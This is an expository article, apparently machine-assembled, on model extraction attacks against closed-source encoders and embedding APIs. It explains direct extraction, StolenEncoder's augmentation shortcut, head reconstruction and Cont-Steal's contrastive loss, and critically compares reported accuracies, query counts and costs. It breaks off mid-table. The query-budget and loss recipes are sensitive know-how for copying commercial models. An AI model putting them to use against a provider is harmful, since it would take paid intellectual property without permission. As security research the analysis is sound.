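# Model extraction attacks on closed-source encoders and embedding models: techniques and assumptions

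## What an embedding API reveals and what counts as stealing an encoder

An encoder is a machine learning model that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. The numbers work as coordinates in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and developers train encoders to place inputs with similar content close together. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google, sell the use of encoders but keep the weights secret. Weights are the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that determine what a model computes. Customers use such an encoder through an embedding API, a paid interface that takes an input and returns its vector.

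A model extraction attack builds a copy of a closed model from the vectors its API returns. The attacker sends a set of inputs (the query set) to the closed model (the target encoder), then trains a second model (the copied encoder) to produce the same vectors. A few attacks skip the training and calculate some of the target's weights directly.

### What the customer sends and receives

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings*, a customer sends a piece of text and the name of a model, and receives the vector, the model's name and a count of tokens, the word fragments by which OpenAI bills. The response contains nothing about the network's layers or its training data. By default, text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers and text-embedding-3-large returns 3,072. Every vector has length 1, and according to OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ*, this holds even when the customer requests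 a vector with fewer numbers. Closed encoders now handle more than text. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) announced a Google model that places text, images, video, audio and documents in a single space, with 3,072 numbers per vector by default.

Customers compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones. For vectors of length 1, it is the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products. To build a search engine, a customer embeds every document once and stores the vectors in an index. When a user types a query, the customer embeds it with the same encoder and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. To build a classifier, the customer embeds some labelled examples and trains a small model on the vectors. OpenAI's guide does this with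 food reviews, predicting each review's star rating from the embedding of its text.

In an ordinary prediction service, the provider runs the classifier as well as the encoder, so the customer sees only a label or some confidence scores, as Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *StolenEncoder*. An embedding API returns much more per query. For a ResNet-50, a common image network, the output is usually a vector of 2,048 numbers. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) hypothesised in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* that this larger output makes encoders easier to extract than classifiers.

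### How contrastive training makes an encoder

Many of the encoders in the attack literature come from contrastive training, which needs no human labels. The standard example for images is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced. The method takes a batch of N images and makes two altered versions, or views, of each one by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns each of the 2N views into a vector h. A small extra network, the projection head, turns h into a shorter vector z, and the training objective applies to z. For two views i and j of the same image, the contrastive loss is

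$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and τ, the temperature, is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. The loss is small when view i lies much closer to its partner than to the views of all other images in the batch. With batches of 8,192 images each pair competes against 16,382 wrong candidates. Other versions pair different things: CLIP, an OpenAI encoder, learned from images and their captions.

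After training, the developer discards the projection head and keeps the encoder, so a customer of such a service would receive h, not z. Chen and colleagues measured the quality of h by linear evaluation, which means freezing the encoder, training a linear classifier on its embeddings and recording the classifier's accuracy. The classifier reached 76.5% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 image classes. In papers on extraction, "downstream accuracy" means this kind of score.

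The loss depends only on cosine similarities between the z vectors. Rotating all the h vectors together need not change it, because the first layer of the head can undo the rotation. The objective therefore doesn't determine the orientation of the embedding space, so a copy can reproduce every distance between embeddings even if all its coordinates differ from the original's.

### Extraction, and what it is not

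Model extraction through a paid interface goes back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016). Their simplest case was logistic regression, a model that takes an input x with d features and returns the confidence value 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+β)). Inverting that formula turns each answer into a linear equation in the unknown w and β. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for the model with high probability. Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on models they had trained in their own Amazon and BigML accounts. They copied one Amazon model with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The first motive they considered was financial, since a customer who can copy a model no longer has to pay for predictions.

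Deep networks do not reduce to a few linear equations, and copies of them are usually imperfect, so an attacker has to decide what a copy should be good at. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguished two aims in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer to the underlying task. Fidelity is how often it gives the target's answer, right or wrong. The two conflict wherever the target makes mistakes, since a faithful copy has to repeat them. An attacker who wants a free classifier cares about accuracy, while one who wants to use the copy to prepare further attacks on the target needs fidelity.

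Fidelity is also harder to get by training. Jagielski and colleagues extracted a classifier of clothing images several times, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Agreement with the target reached 93.4% on test images but only about 60% on random noise. Fixing the randomness raised agreement on test images only to 93.7%. An embedding vector gives the copy more to match than probabilities for ten kinds of clothing, so 93% is not an upper limit for encoders. The gap between test images and noise shows that a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were used to measure it.

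The terms "accuracy" and "fidelity" are still in use, though not always with their original meanings. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) keeps the original definitions, whereas *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) defines accuracy as agreement with the target on natural inputs and fidelity as agreement on adversarial ones. The original definitions have to be adapted for encoders, because an embedding has no correct answer to check against. Accuracy is instead measured on downstream tasks, and fidelity is how close the copy's vectors are to the target's.

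Several neighbouring activities use the same interface or have a similar result:

- Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. The mathematics is that of extraction, and the difference lies in whether the provider permits it. OpenAI tells customers that they own the embeddings they receive, but owning the vectors does not settle whether a customer may train a rival encoder on them.
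- Embedding inversion recovers the input. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) the attacker holds a vector from, say, a leaked database, can query the encoder that made it, and wants the original text.
- Membership inference asks whether a particular record was in the training data. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, class it with inversion as an attack that goes from a model to data, whereas extraction goes from a model to another model.
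- Stealing the file that holds the weights is plain theft. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) excludes it from extraction for that reason.

An extracted copy can still help with other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noted that many attacks on training data work better when the attacker has access to the model's internals.

### Five grades of success

Here f is the target encoder and f̂ is the copy. "Stealing the encoder" can mean any of the following, listed from most to least demanding.

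| Grade | Condition | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Every weight of the copy equals the corresponding weight of the target | The target itself |
| Weights up to a symmetry | The weights are equal after a reordering or rescaling of neurons that leaves the output unchanged | The target's function and a view of its inner workings |
| Same vectors | f̂(x) = f(x) for every input x | A replacement for the API, including for indexes that already exist |
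| Same geometry | f̂(x) = Q f(x) for every x, with one fixed rotation or reflection Q | A replacement for the API on new indexes |
| Equal downstream accuracy | Classifiers trained on either encoder's embeddings score the same on the chosen tasks | A replacement for those tasks |

An attacker cannot determine a model's exact weights from queries alone, because different weights can compute the same function. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. Neither does swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their connections. Jagielski and colleagues therefore called exact extraction a strawman and considered the hardest realistic goal to be a model that agrees with the target on every input. Algebraic attacks aim to recover the target's weights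 only up to such symmetries.

Each grade in the table implies the ones below it, with a small exception at the last step, from geometry to downstream accuracy. Identical weights are trivially equal up to a symmetry, and weights that differ only by a symmetry produce the same vectors. Identical vectors have identical geometry, with Q as the identity. Identical geometry gives the same accuracy for linear classifiers. If a classifier on the target scores an input by w·f(x), the weights Qw give the same score on the copy, because rotating both vectors preserves their dot product. But rotation can change the accuracy of classifiers that use one coordinate at a time, such as the random forest in OpenAI's own example.

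None of the implications holds in reverse. Identical vectors do not imply identical weights, because a network may contain a neuron that never fires, whose weights could be anything. Equal downstream accuracy is an even weaker condition than identical vectors. Dziedzic and colleagues copied an encoder with 9,000 queries and tested both models on photographs of house numbers, where the copy's embeddings gave 67.3% accuracy and the target's gave 65.1%. The copy was a slightly better product for that task, but it did not return the target's vectors, since those would have given the same accuracy.

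In practice, researchers can only check the "same vectors" grade on a sample, and they report average closeness. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks agree on all inputs is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general, even with access to both sets of weights. If all vectors have length 1 and every vector of the copy lies within a distance ε of the target's, any cosine similarity is off by at most 2ε. An error of 0.01 would rarely change a classifier's prediction, but it could swap two search results that score 0.81 and 0.80.

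### A copy turned by 90 degrees

The difference between copying an encoder's vectors and copying its geometry is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose the target encoder embeds three texts, and the copy has learned the same arrangement but with every vector rotated 90° anticlockwise, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a).

| Text | Target encoder | Copied encoder |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
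| "puppy" | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| "invoice" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The target encoder gives "puppy" a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "dog" and 0.6 with "invoice", and gives "dog" and "invoice" a similarity of 0. The copy gives the same three values. An attacker who uses the copy to embed both new documents and the queries gets the same search results as the target would have given.

Suppose a company has already indexed "dog" and "invoice" with the target encoder, and the attacker queries that index with the copy. The copy's vector for "puppy" is (−0.6, 0.8). Its similarity is −0.6 to the stored vector for "dog" and 0.8 to the stored vector for "invoice", so the search ranks "invoice" first. Even the query "dog" scores 0 against the stored vector for "dog". The copy exactly reproduces the target's similarities between texts, but it is useless for searching an index built with the target.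 An attacker who also has the target vectors for a few texts can calculate the rotation and undo it.

Paying customers face a similar problem when a provider changes models. Google's API documentation, *Embeddings*, warns that vectors from gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 are incompatible, although both have 3,072 numbers by default, so anyone who upgrades has to embed all existing data again. The two embedding spaces probably differ by more than a rotation.

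Rotation also affects whether embeddings can be shortened. OpenAI and Google train their encoders so that the first few hundred numbers of a vector work as a smaller embedding. Rotation mixes the coordinates, so the first few hundred numbers of a rotated copy don't work this way unless the attacker trains for it.

Downstream accuracy can stay the same under even worse distortion. Suppose a different copy multiplies the second coordinate by ten, so that "puppy" becomes (0.8, 6). A linear classifier can divide the matching weight by ten and make the same predictions. But the similarity of "puppy" to "dog" drops from 0.8 to about 0.13, and its similarity to "invoice" rises to 0.99, so the copy could pass every classification test in a paper and still fail at search.

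### The premises of an attack

Papers tend to describe the attacker's access as black-box, which *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines as having no knowledge of the target's internal structure. This term covers attackers in very different positions, so comparing attacks requires specifying five assumptions: what the API returns, what query data the attacker has, what the attacker knows about the architecture and backbone, what they know about the training recipe, and their budget.

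APIs can differ in how much they return. For classifiers, Jagielski and colleagues listed a scale from a bare label to the full set of raw scores, and Tramèr and colleagues found that withholding confidence values could multiply the number of queries an attack needs by up to 100. An embedding API can likewise return the whole vector, a shortened one or a rounded one. It may also reveal facts about the model; *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) mentions the architecture family and possibly the pre-training datasets.

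Liu and colleagues distinguished three situations for query data. The attacker may hold some of the images the provider trained the target on, other images from the same distribution, or images from a different distribution. The last is the natural assumption when the provider trained on private data.

An attacker who knows the target's architecture can give the copy the same design. For attackers who don't know it, Liu and colleagues proposed choosing a network powerful enough to imitate most targets. The provider may also have started from a public pre-trained network, called the backbone. An attacker who can identify and download it has a version of the target from before the provider's own training.

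Some attacks depend on knowing the training recipe, which covers the loss, the augmentations and settings such as the temperature. Dziedzic and colleagues tried to rebuild the discarded projection head, which in practice requires knowing the provider's augmentations and loss. Their simpler attack matched the returned vectors directly and needed neither.

An attacker's budget includes the number of queries, their price and the computing time for training the copy. Queries to text encoders are cheap. Embedding one million passages of 100 tokens each would cost about $2 with OpenAI's small model and $13 with its large one, at the prices in OpenAI's guide, and $15 at the rate of $0.15 per million tokens in Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API*. OpenAI also allows customers to publish texts together with their embeddings, and an attacker can use any such pairs for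 free.

An attack that assumes the attacker has more data can also need fewer queries. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of house-number photographs with only 250 queries. The copy reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for the target. Ordinary training with 4,000 queries reached 94.3%. But the attacker in the 250-query experiment also had all 73,257 of the target's training images, without the labels.

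## Training a copy to reproduce the returned vectors

The simplest extraction attack, which Dziedzic and colleagues call direct extraction, uses the returned vectors as training targets. The attacker sends each unlabelled image in the query set to the API once and stores the returned vector. They then build a local network whose output has the same length as the stored vectors. During training, the network computes vectors for a small batch of images, a loss function measures how far these are from the stored ones, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Because the vectors are stored, training for a hundred epochs (full passes through the query set) requires no more queries than training for one.

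### Squared distance and cosine similarity

The loss function has to turn the difference between the copy's vector u and the target's vector v into a single number. Two common choices are the squared distance and the cosine similarity, and a line of algebra connects them:

$$\|u-v\|^2 = (\|u\|-\|v\|)^2 + 2\,\|u\|\,\|v\|\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

where θ is the angle between the vectors. The first term is the error in length, and the second comes from the error in direction. When both vectors have length 1, the first term vanishes and the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ. Reducing the average squared distance is then the same as raising the average cosine similarity. This is the situation for an attacker who copies OpenAI's text embeddings, provided the copy also scales its outputs to length 1.

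The image encoders in this section don't return unit vectors, so the choice between cosine similarity and squared distance matters. If the target returns (3, 4) and the copy returns (0.6, 0.8), the cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, while the squared distance is 16. A copy that shrinks every vector by the same factor loses nothing that a classifier needs, but if the factor varies between vectors, the copy loses whatever information the target's lengths held.

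Experiments have given conflicting results on whether matching the vectors' lengths improves the copy. Liu and colleagues copied an encoder trained on CIFAR10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and tested the copies on traffic signs. Training by distance gave 79.4% accuracy and training by cosine similarity gave 61.1%, a gap they attributed to cosine similarity ignoring length. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, found the reverse for another CIFAR10 encoder. Squared distance gave 32.8% on traffic signs and an average of 61.0% over seven tasks, while cosine similarity gave 55.5% and 72.5%.

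The two experiments differed in several ways. Liu and colleagues used the unsquared distance and a downstream classifier with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues used a linear classifier, and their copy had to match an average of ten vectors per image. Neither paper isolates the cause, but an attacker can try both losses on the stored vectors, without new queries, and keep the better copy.

### StolenEncoder's shortcut

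A network with millions of weights can fit a few thousand stored vectors and still produce poor vectors for new images. Developers usually counter this with augmentation, training on randomly altered versions of each image. An attacker lacks the target's vectors for the altered versions and would need another query to get each one. StolenEncoder, an attack proposed by Liu and colleagues, uses augmentation without these extra queries.

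As before, f is the target and f̂ is the copy. Let D be the query set, |D| the number of images in it, and d a distance between vectors. A(x) is a randomly altered version of image x, which the attacker makes by flipping it, changing its colours or turning it grey. The first loss term is direct extraction on the original images:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)$$

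The obvious second term compares the two encoders on the altered images:

$$\mathcal{L}_2' = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f(A(x)), \hat f(A(x))\big)$$

Augmentation works best with a fresh alteration in every epoch. Over e epochs the second term therefore needs e|D| queries, which brings the total to (e + 1)|D|. Liu and colleagues assumed that the target returns nearly the same vector for an image and its altered version, f(A(x)) ≈ f(x), and replaced the unknown vector with the stored one:

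$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f(x), \hat f(A(x))\big)$$

The attack minimises L₁ + λL₂, with λ = 20 by default, and needs |D| queries, one for each image in the dataset. Training on 2,500 images for 100 epochs therefore takes 2,500 queries instead of 252,500.

The saving determines whether the attack makes economic sense. Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai's commercial image encoder, which cost $3.20 per 1,000 queries, so their 5,000 queries cost $16. With the exact second term, the same attack would have taken 505,000 queries and cost $1,616. That is more than the $931.60 they paid Clarifai to embed all the images of their four test tasks in the ordinary way.

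### Does the target ignore the alterations?

The argument that an encoder returns similar vectors for an image and an altered version of it, f(A(x)) ≈ f(x), is based on contrastive training. But SimCLR trains the projection head's outputs for two altered versions of an image to be similar, while the API returns the vectors that go into the head. Those vectors can change with an image's colours as long as the head removes the change.

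Measurements by Dziedzic and colleagues are consistent with this. While testing a way to detect attackers, they checked how well the distance between two vectors shows that both come from altered versions of one image. At thresholds that wrongly matched about 28% of unrelated queries, they missed 26.4% of the true matches using the vectors from before the head and 19.3% using the head's output. So the returned vectors were less stable than we would expect from the training objective, and a sizeable minority of altered versions were no closer together than some unrelated images.

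Liu and colleagues tested the premise by comparing copies trained with the shortcut and with the exact term. For the CIFAR10 encoder, the shortcut scored 79.2% on traffic signs. The exact term scored 79.1% but needed a hundred times as many queries. With 1,500 images, the shortcut scored 77.7% and the exact term 76.7%. However, the test favoured the shortcut, because the target's SimCLR training had used the same alterations as the attack (flips, colour changes and greyscale).

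Wu and colleagues dispute the premise. They cut 50 altered patches from an image, embedded them, and found that the patches' vectors were more similar to their own average than to the vector of the original image. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average is close to its members by construction, and for vectors of equal length no other direction has a higher mean cosine similarity to them. Their two-dimensional plot of five images with 500 patches each is more persuasive. In it, some patches lay apart from the rest of their image's patches and towards other images.

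Their patches were crops, which can remove half the object, and StolenEncoder's default alterations don't include crops. Liu and colleagues got 74.8% accuracy with crops alone, the lowest of the four alterations they tried individually, and 78.5% with colour changes alone. All 15 combinations of the four gave at least 71.5%, compared with 51.5% for no alterations, so the attacker doesn't need to know which alterations the provider used.

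The closest thing to a test on an encoder without such training is the attack on CLIP, which was trained on images and captions with cropping as the only augmentation. That training doesn't require CLIP to return the same vector when a photograph is turned grey, and a caption that mentions a red car gives it a reason to return a different one. The attack still used flips, colour changes and greyscale, and the copy kept at least 93% of CLIP's accuracy on each of four tasks. Liu and colleagues did not test the exact second term on CLIP, so this result doesn't show whether the premise roughly holds or fails without much harm.

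The assumption that the target ignores colour and orientation could well be false without much harm. The term L₂ trains the copy to ignore them either way. If the target's vectors do change with colour or orientation, the copy becomes less faithful, but a classifier of digits or clothing built on it may work better. The copy would do worse on tasks that depend on the ignored property, such as sorting products by colour or telling a left-turn arrow from a right-turn arrow.

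### What the copies scored

Liu and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 target encoders themselves with SimCLR, one each on CIFAR10, Food101 (photographs of food) and STL10 (everyday photographs). They queried each target with ImageNet images, using 5% as many images as the target was trained on. They also attacked CLIP, Clarifai's encoder and an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet, using STL10 images as queries. The copy was always a ResNet-34. The table gives downstream accuracy in per cent, first for the target and then for the copy.

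| Target encoder | Queries | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 5,250 | 97.6 / 97.7 | 90.0 / 90.4 | 57.0 / 73.5 | 75.0 / 74.6 |
| Food101 | 4,545 | 97.9 / 98.0 | 89.9 / 90.6 | 62.2 / 77.5 | 79.7 / 78.1 |
| CIFAR10 | 2,500 | 97.9 / 98.0 | 89.4 / 90.3 | 59.6 / 77.0 | 80.7 / 79.4 |
| ImageNet (Google) | 64,058 | 98.2 / 98.7 | 91.5 / 89.9 | 72.7 / 78.6 | 75.3 / 77.0 |
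| CLIP (OpenAI) | 113,000 | 98.7 / 96.6 | 90.4 / 84.8 | 70.9 / 71.3 | 80.5 / 74.5 |
| Clarifai | 5,000 | 97.4 / 97.0 | 89.6 / 88.2 | 67.2 / 68.4 | 61.0 / 58.2 |

The copies reached at least 98% of the target's accuracy for the three home-made encoders and at least 93% for the other three. Training the copies took little compute. OpenAI had used 592 GPUs for 432 hours to train CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs, while training the copy of CLIP took 54 hours on a single GPU.

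The source of the query images made little difference in these experiments. For the CIFAR10 encoder, accuracy on traffic signs was 78.8% with images from the target's own training set, 78.8% with other CIFAR10 images and 79.4% with ImageNet images. But ImageNet is very broad, and the source mattered more when Wu and colleagues used narrower sets of 2,500 images each in their own attack on a CIFAR10 encoder. Their copies scored 81.3% on CIFAR10 when queried with CIFAR10 images, 68.5% with traffic signs and 63.6% with house numbers. An attacker therefore needs images with some variety, but not the provider's data.

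The copy also needs enough capacity. When Liu and colleagues copied a ResNet-34 into a much smaller MobileNetV2, the copy was less accurate than the target. Longer training helped without requiring more queries. After 200 epochs instead of 100, the copy of the CIFAR10 encoder reached 81.7% on traffic signs, one point above the target. A copy trained with the standard distillation method for classifiers, which converts both vectors to probabilities and matches those, scored only 9.5%.

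StolenEncoder did much worse when Wu and colleagues ran it for comparison with their own attack. With 2,500 queries to a CIFAR10 encoder, the copy kept 98.8% of the target's accuracy on digits and 92.0% on house numbers, but only 79.0% on CIFAR10 and 63.7% on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues had reported 98% on traffic signs. A weak baseline would have made Wu and colleagues' own attack look better. They also used a smaller copy, a ResNet-18, and a linear classifier, which can extract less from a flawed embedding than a classifier with hidden layers. The 98% figure therefore depends on how the attacker uses the embeddings.

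### An attacker who never queries

An attacker with 2,500 images can use SimCLR to train an encoder from scratch on them, without querying the target. Liu and colleagues included this approach as a control. On traffic signs, the encoder trained without queries scored 71.4%, while direct extraction without augmentation scored only 51.5%, despite using 2,500 paid queries.

The likely reason is that SimCLR trains on new alterations of every image in each epoch, while plain regression reuses the same 2,500 images. StolenEncoder, which uses both the target's vectors and augmentation, reached 79.2%. Most of its advantage over plain regression therefore came from augmentation, and the contribution of the stolen vectors is better measured from the 71.4% reached without queries. The target scored 80.7%, so StolenEncoder closed 7.8 points of a 9.3-point gap. That is a good result for 2,500 queries,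 but reaching 98% of the target's accuracy is less impressive given that the attacker could have reached 89% without any queries. With 1,500 images the vectors helped more, raising accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

The same control casts doubt on another result. Liu and colleagues attacked CIFAR10 encoders with seven different architectures and judged the attack effective on all of them because the copies scored close to or above their targets. On traffic signs, copies of the two ResNets reached 76.8% and 79.4%. Copies of the other five scored between 41.7% and 61.7%, so the attacker would have done better on this task by training on the 2,500 images without querying the API.

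They ran the control only for the CIFAR10 encoder, but their results allow a rough version of it for CLIP. The CLIP copy was trained on all 113,000 images in STL10. One of the target encoders they trained themselves, a SimCLR model, learned from 105,000 of the same images without using CLIP. It scored 97.6% on digits, 90.0% on clothing and 75.0% on traffic signs, while the CLIP copy scored 96.6%, 84.8% and 74.5%. The copy did better only on house numbers, with 71.3% against 57.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the SimCLR encoder was a smaller network and worked with smaller images, but it gives little reason to credit CLIP with the copy's accuracy on the other three tasks.

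### Copies that beat the target

On house numbers, the copy of the CIFAR10 encoder scored 77.0% and the target 59.6%. The copy is useful but not faithful to the target, because a gap that large means their classifiers must have disagreed on at least 17.4% of the test images.

Liu and colleagues suspect that their copy outperformed the target on house numbers because those images resemble ImageNet, the source of the queries, more than they resemble the target's training images. Wu and colleagues also saw copies outperform their targets, and suggest that the target had overfitted its training data. Under either explanation, the copy's advantage would come from its own images and training. In the clearest case, a VGG19 (an older type of image network) trained on CIFAR10 scored 26.9% on traffic signs, and its copy scored 41.7%.

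### Matching vectors or rebuilding the head

Dziedzic and colleagues tested whether an attacker gains anything by reconstructing the provider's training set-up, including the discarded projection head. They compared direct extraction with two alternatives. In one, the attacker trains a substitute head on the target's vectors for pairs of altered images, then uses it to train the copy. In the other, the attacker uses the real head's output, which the provider has carelessly exposed. Every attack used 9,000 queries to a CIFAR10 encoder. The researchers also varied the loss function. One option was SimCLR's contrastive loss, usually called InfoNCE, which here pulls the copy's vector towards the target's vector for the same image and pushes it away from those for other images.

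| Attack and loss | CIFAR10 | STL10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoder | 79.0 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| Direct, squared error | 75.5 | 64.8 | 58.8 |
| Direct, InfoNCE | 75.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| Direct, soft nearest neighbours (another contrastive loss) | 76.9 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Direct, supervised contrastive (needs labelled queries) | 78.5 | 63.1 | 67.1 |
| Direct, Wasserstein distance | 63.9 | 50.8 | 49.5 |
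| Direct, Barlow Twins (matches correlations between coordinates) | 26.9 | 26.6 | 26.2 |
| Substitute head | 59.9 | 52.8 | 56.3 |
| Real head, InfoNCE | 75.6 | 65.0 | 69.8 |

The substitute head made the copy much worse. With the same InfoNCE loss, access to the real head improved on direct extraction by at most 0.4 points, so a provider gains little protection by keeping the head secret.

Squared error did far better here than plain regression did for Liu and colleagues, although both are direct extraction without augmentation. Dziedzic and colleagues used more than three times as many queries, drawn from the same dataset as the target's training data. Their queries were 9,000 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR10 test set, so the CIFAR10 column may overstate how well the attacks worked if any of those images were also used for scoring. The other two columns don't have this problem.

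The best loss also depended on the number of queries. With 1,000 photographs of house numbers as queries, squared error gave 43.4% on CIFAR10 and InfoNCE gave 38.6%. With 50,000, InfoNCE gave 71.8% and squared error gave 61.6%.

Dziedzic and colleagues also tested their hypothesis that long output vectors make encoders easier to steal than classifiers. They added a classification layer to a CIFAR10 encoder and trained a copy of the resulting classifier using only its labels. Even after they retrained its last layer, this copy scored only 66.9% on CIFAR10 and 38.1% on house numbers, while a copy trained on embeddings scored 75.5% and 69.6%. The difference was larger on house numbers, which were unrelated to the labels, as one would expect if the embedding reveals features that the label leaves out.

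### How close the vectors were

Dziedzic and colleagues also measured the average distance between the copy's vectors and the target's on the target's training images. As a baseline, they trained a separate encoder on the same data from a different random start, without using the target's outputs, and its distance from the target was 34.1. For a copy trained with squared error, the distance was 26.6 after 9,000 queries and 14.6 after 50,000. With the soft nearest neighbours loss, the distances were 14.4 and 12.8. With InfoNCE they were 44 and 40, both larger than the baseline.

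Such a copy can still be useful. InfoNCE compares only directions, so the copy can return vectors of any length, but the distance also counts errors in length. An average cosine similarity would have shown whether the directions matched. Even the best distance here is more than a third of the baseline's, so none of these copies came close to the "same vectors" grade. Downstream accuracy is also a poor measure of this kind of fidelity, because squared error and InfoNCE both gave 75.5% on CIFAR10 at 9,000 queries.

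### A larger target

In a harder test, Dziedzic and colleagues attacked a public ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images. They queried it with ImageNet images too, so the attacker had some of the target's training data.

| Encoder | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 | House numbers | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 90.3 | 71.5 | 94.9 | 79.4 | 91.9 |
| Squared error, 200,000 queries | 56.1 | 22.6 | 47.8 | 55.4 | 87.6 |
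| InfoNCE, 100,000 queries | 68.1 | 38.9 | 63.1 | 61.5 | 89.0 |
| InfoNCE, 200,000 queries | 79.0 | 53.4 | 81.2 | 48.3 | 90.5 |
| InfoNCE, 250,000 queries | 80.0 | 57.0 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.2 |

The paper's introduction leads with the clothing result, where the copy reached 90.5% accuracy against the target's 91.9%. It used 200,000 queries, fewer than a fifth of the number of images used to train the target. The same copy was 18 points behind the target on CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes, and 31 points behind on house numbers. Accuracy on house numbers fell from 61.5% to 48.3% when the number of queries doubled, then rose to 71.5% with another 50,000. Such large swings suggest that individual training runs vary a lot, so small differences between rows mean little. Dziedzic and colleagues did not train an encoder on the 200,000 images without the target's vectors, so the table can't show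 how much of the copy's accuracy came from the target.

### What digits and clothing can measure

The test tasks in both papers mostly use small pictures from a few classes, and some are so easy that even a bad encoder scores well. One copy that Dziedzic and colleagues made with 50,000 queries scored 82.1% on clothing but only 13.1% on STL10, where guessing would give 10%. An accuracy of 90% on clothing is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has copied a valuable encoder.

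The tests that Liu and colleagues used have the same weakness. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 98.7% on digits, 90.4% on clothing and 80.5% on traffic signs. A ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 CIFAR10 images scored 97.9%, 89.4% and 80.7% on the same tests. Clarifai's commercial encoder scored only 61.0% on traffic signs. For the real-world encoders, Liu and colleagues enlarged the test images to 224 by 224 pixels, which adds no detail. If the tests barely distinguish CLIP from a small encoder, a copy can match CLIP on them without learning what makes CLIP worth paying for.

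The copies lose much more accuracy on harder tasks. Wu and colleagues ran StolenEncoder on three image collections with 100 to 200 classes. The copy kept 79.8% of the target's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, 44.6% on bird species and 40.0% on types of food. Copies trained with plain regression kept between 28.8% and 34.3%. The experiments were small and run by the developers of a competing attack, but the tasks are closer to the work a customer would buy an encoder for.

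Later research has been slow to move to harder tests. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) still used StolenEncoder as one of three standard attacks to improve on. They trained their own target encoders and tested the copies on image classification but not on search, using digits, clothing, CIFAR10, house numbers and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

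## Getting more from each query: contrastive losses, prototypes and generated inputs

Plain regression (direct extraction with squared distance) and StolenEncoder compare the copy's vector for each image only with the target's vector for the same image. In principle this loses no information, since a copy that reproduced every stored vector would also reproduce every angle between them. But real copies make errors, and a loss computed on one image at a time can't distinguish harmless errors from damaging ones.

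Suppose the target returns two-dimensional vectors of length 1 and places an image of a cat at an angle of 0° and an image of a dog at 20°. Copy A places the cat at 10° and the dog at 30°, while copy B places both at 10°. Both copies have the same squared distance from the target because each is off by 10° on each image. But copy A keeps the cat and dog 20° apart, while copy B gives them identical vectors, which no classifier could tell apart. Only a loss that compares vectors of different images can capture this difference.

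### Cont-Steal's loss

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, built such a loss by adapting SimCLR's contrastive training. In their attack, Cont-Steal, the attacker makes two altered views of every image in a batch of N, sends one view to the target and gives the other to the copy. Let v_i be the target's vector for image i and u_i the copy's. The loss for image i is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_k)/\tau} + \sum_{k\neq i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,u_k)/\tau}}$$

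where sim is cosine similarity and τ is the temperature. The numerator rewards the copy for pointing the same way as the target on the same image, which is the positive pair. The first sum penalises the copy for placing image i near the target's vectors for other images. The second sum penalises it for crowding its own vectors together.

In a batch of the cat, the dog and the truck, the copy's cat vector has one positive partner, the target's cat vector, and four negative partners, the dog and truck vectors from both models. The table gives the average loss over the three images for τ = 0.1, assuming that altering an image doesn't change its vector.

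| Encoder | Cat | Dog | Truck | Mean squared distance | Contrastive loss |
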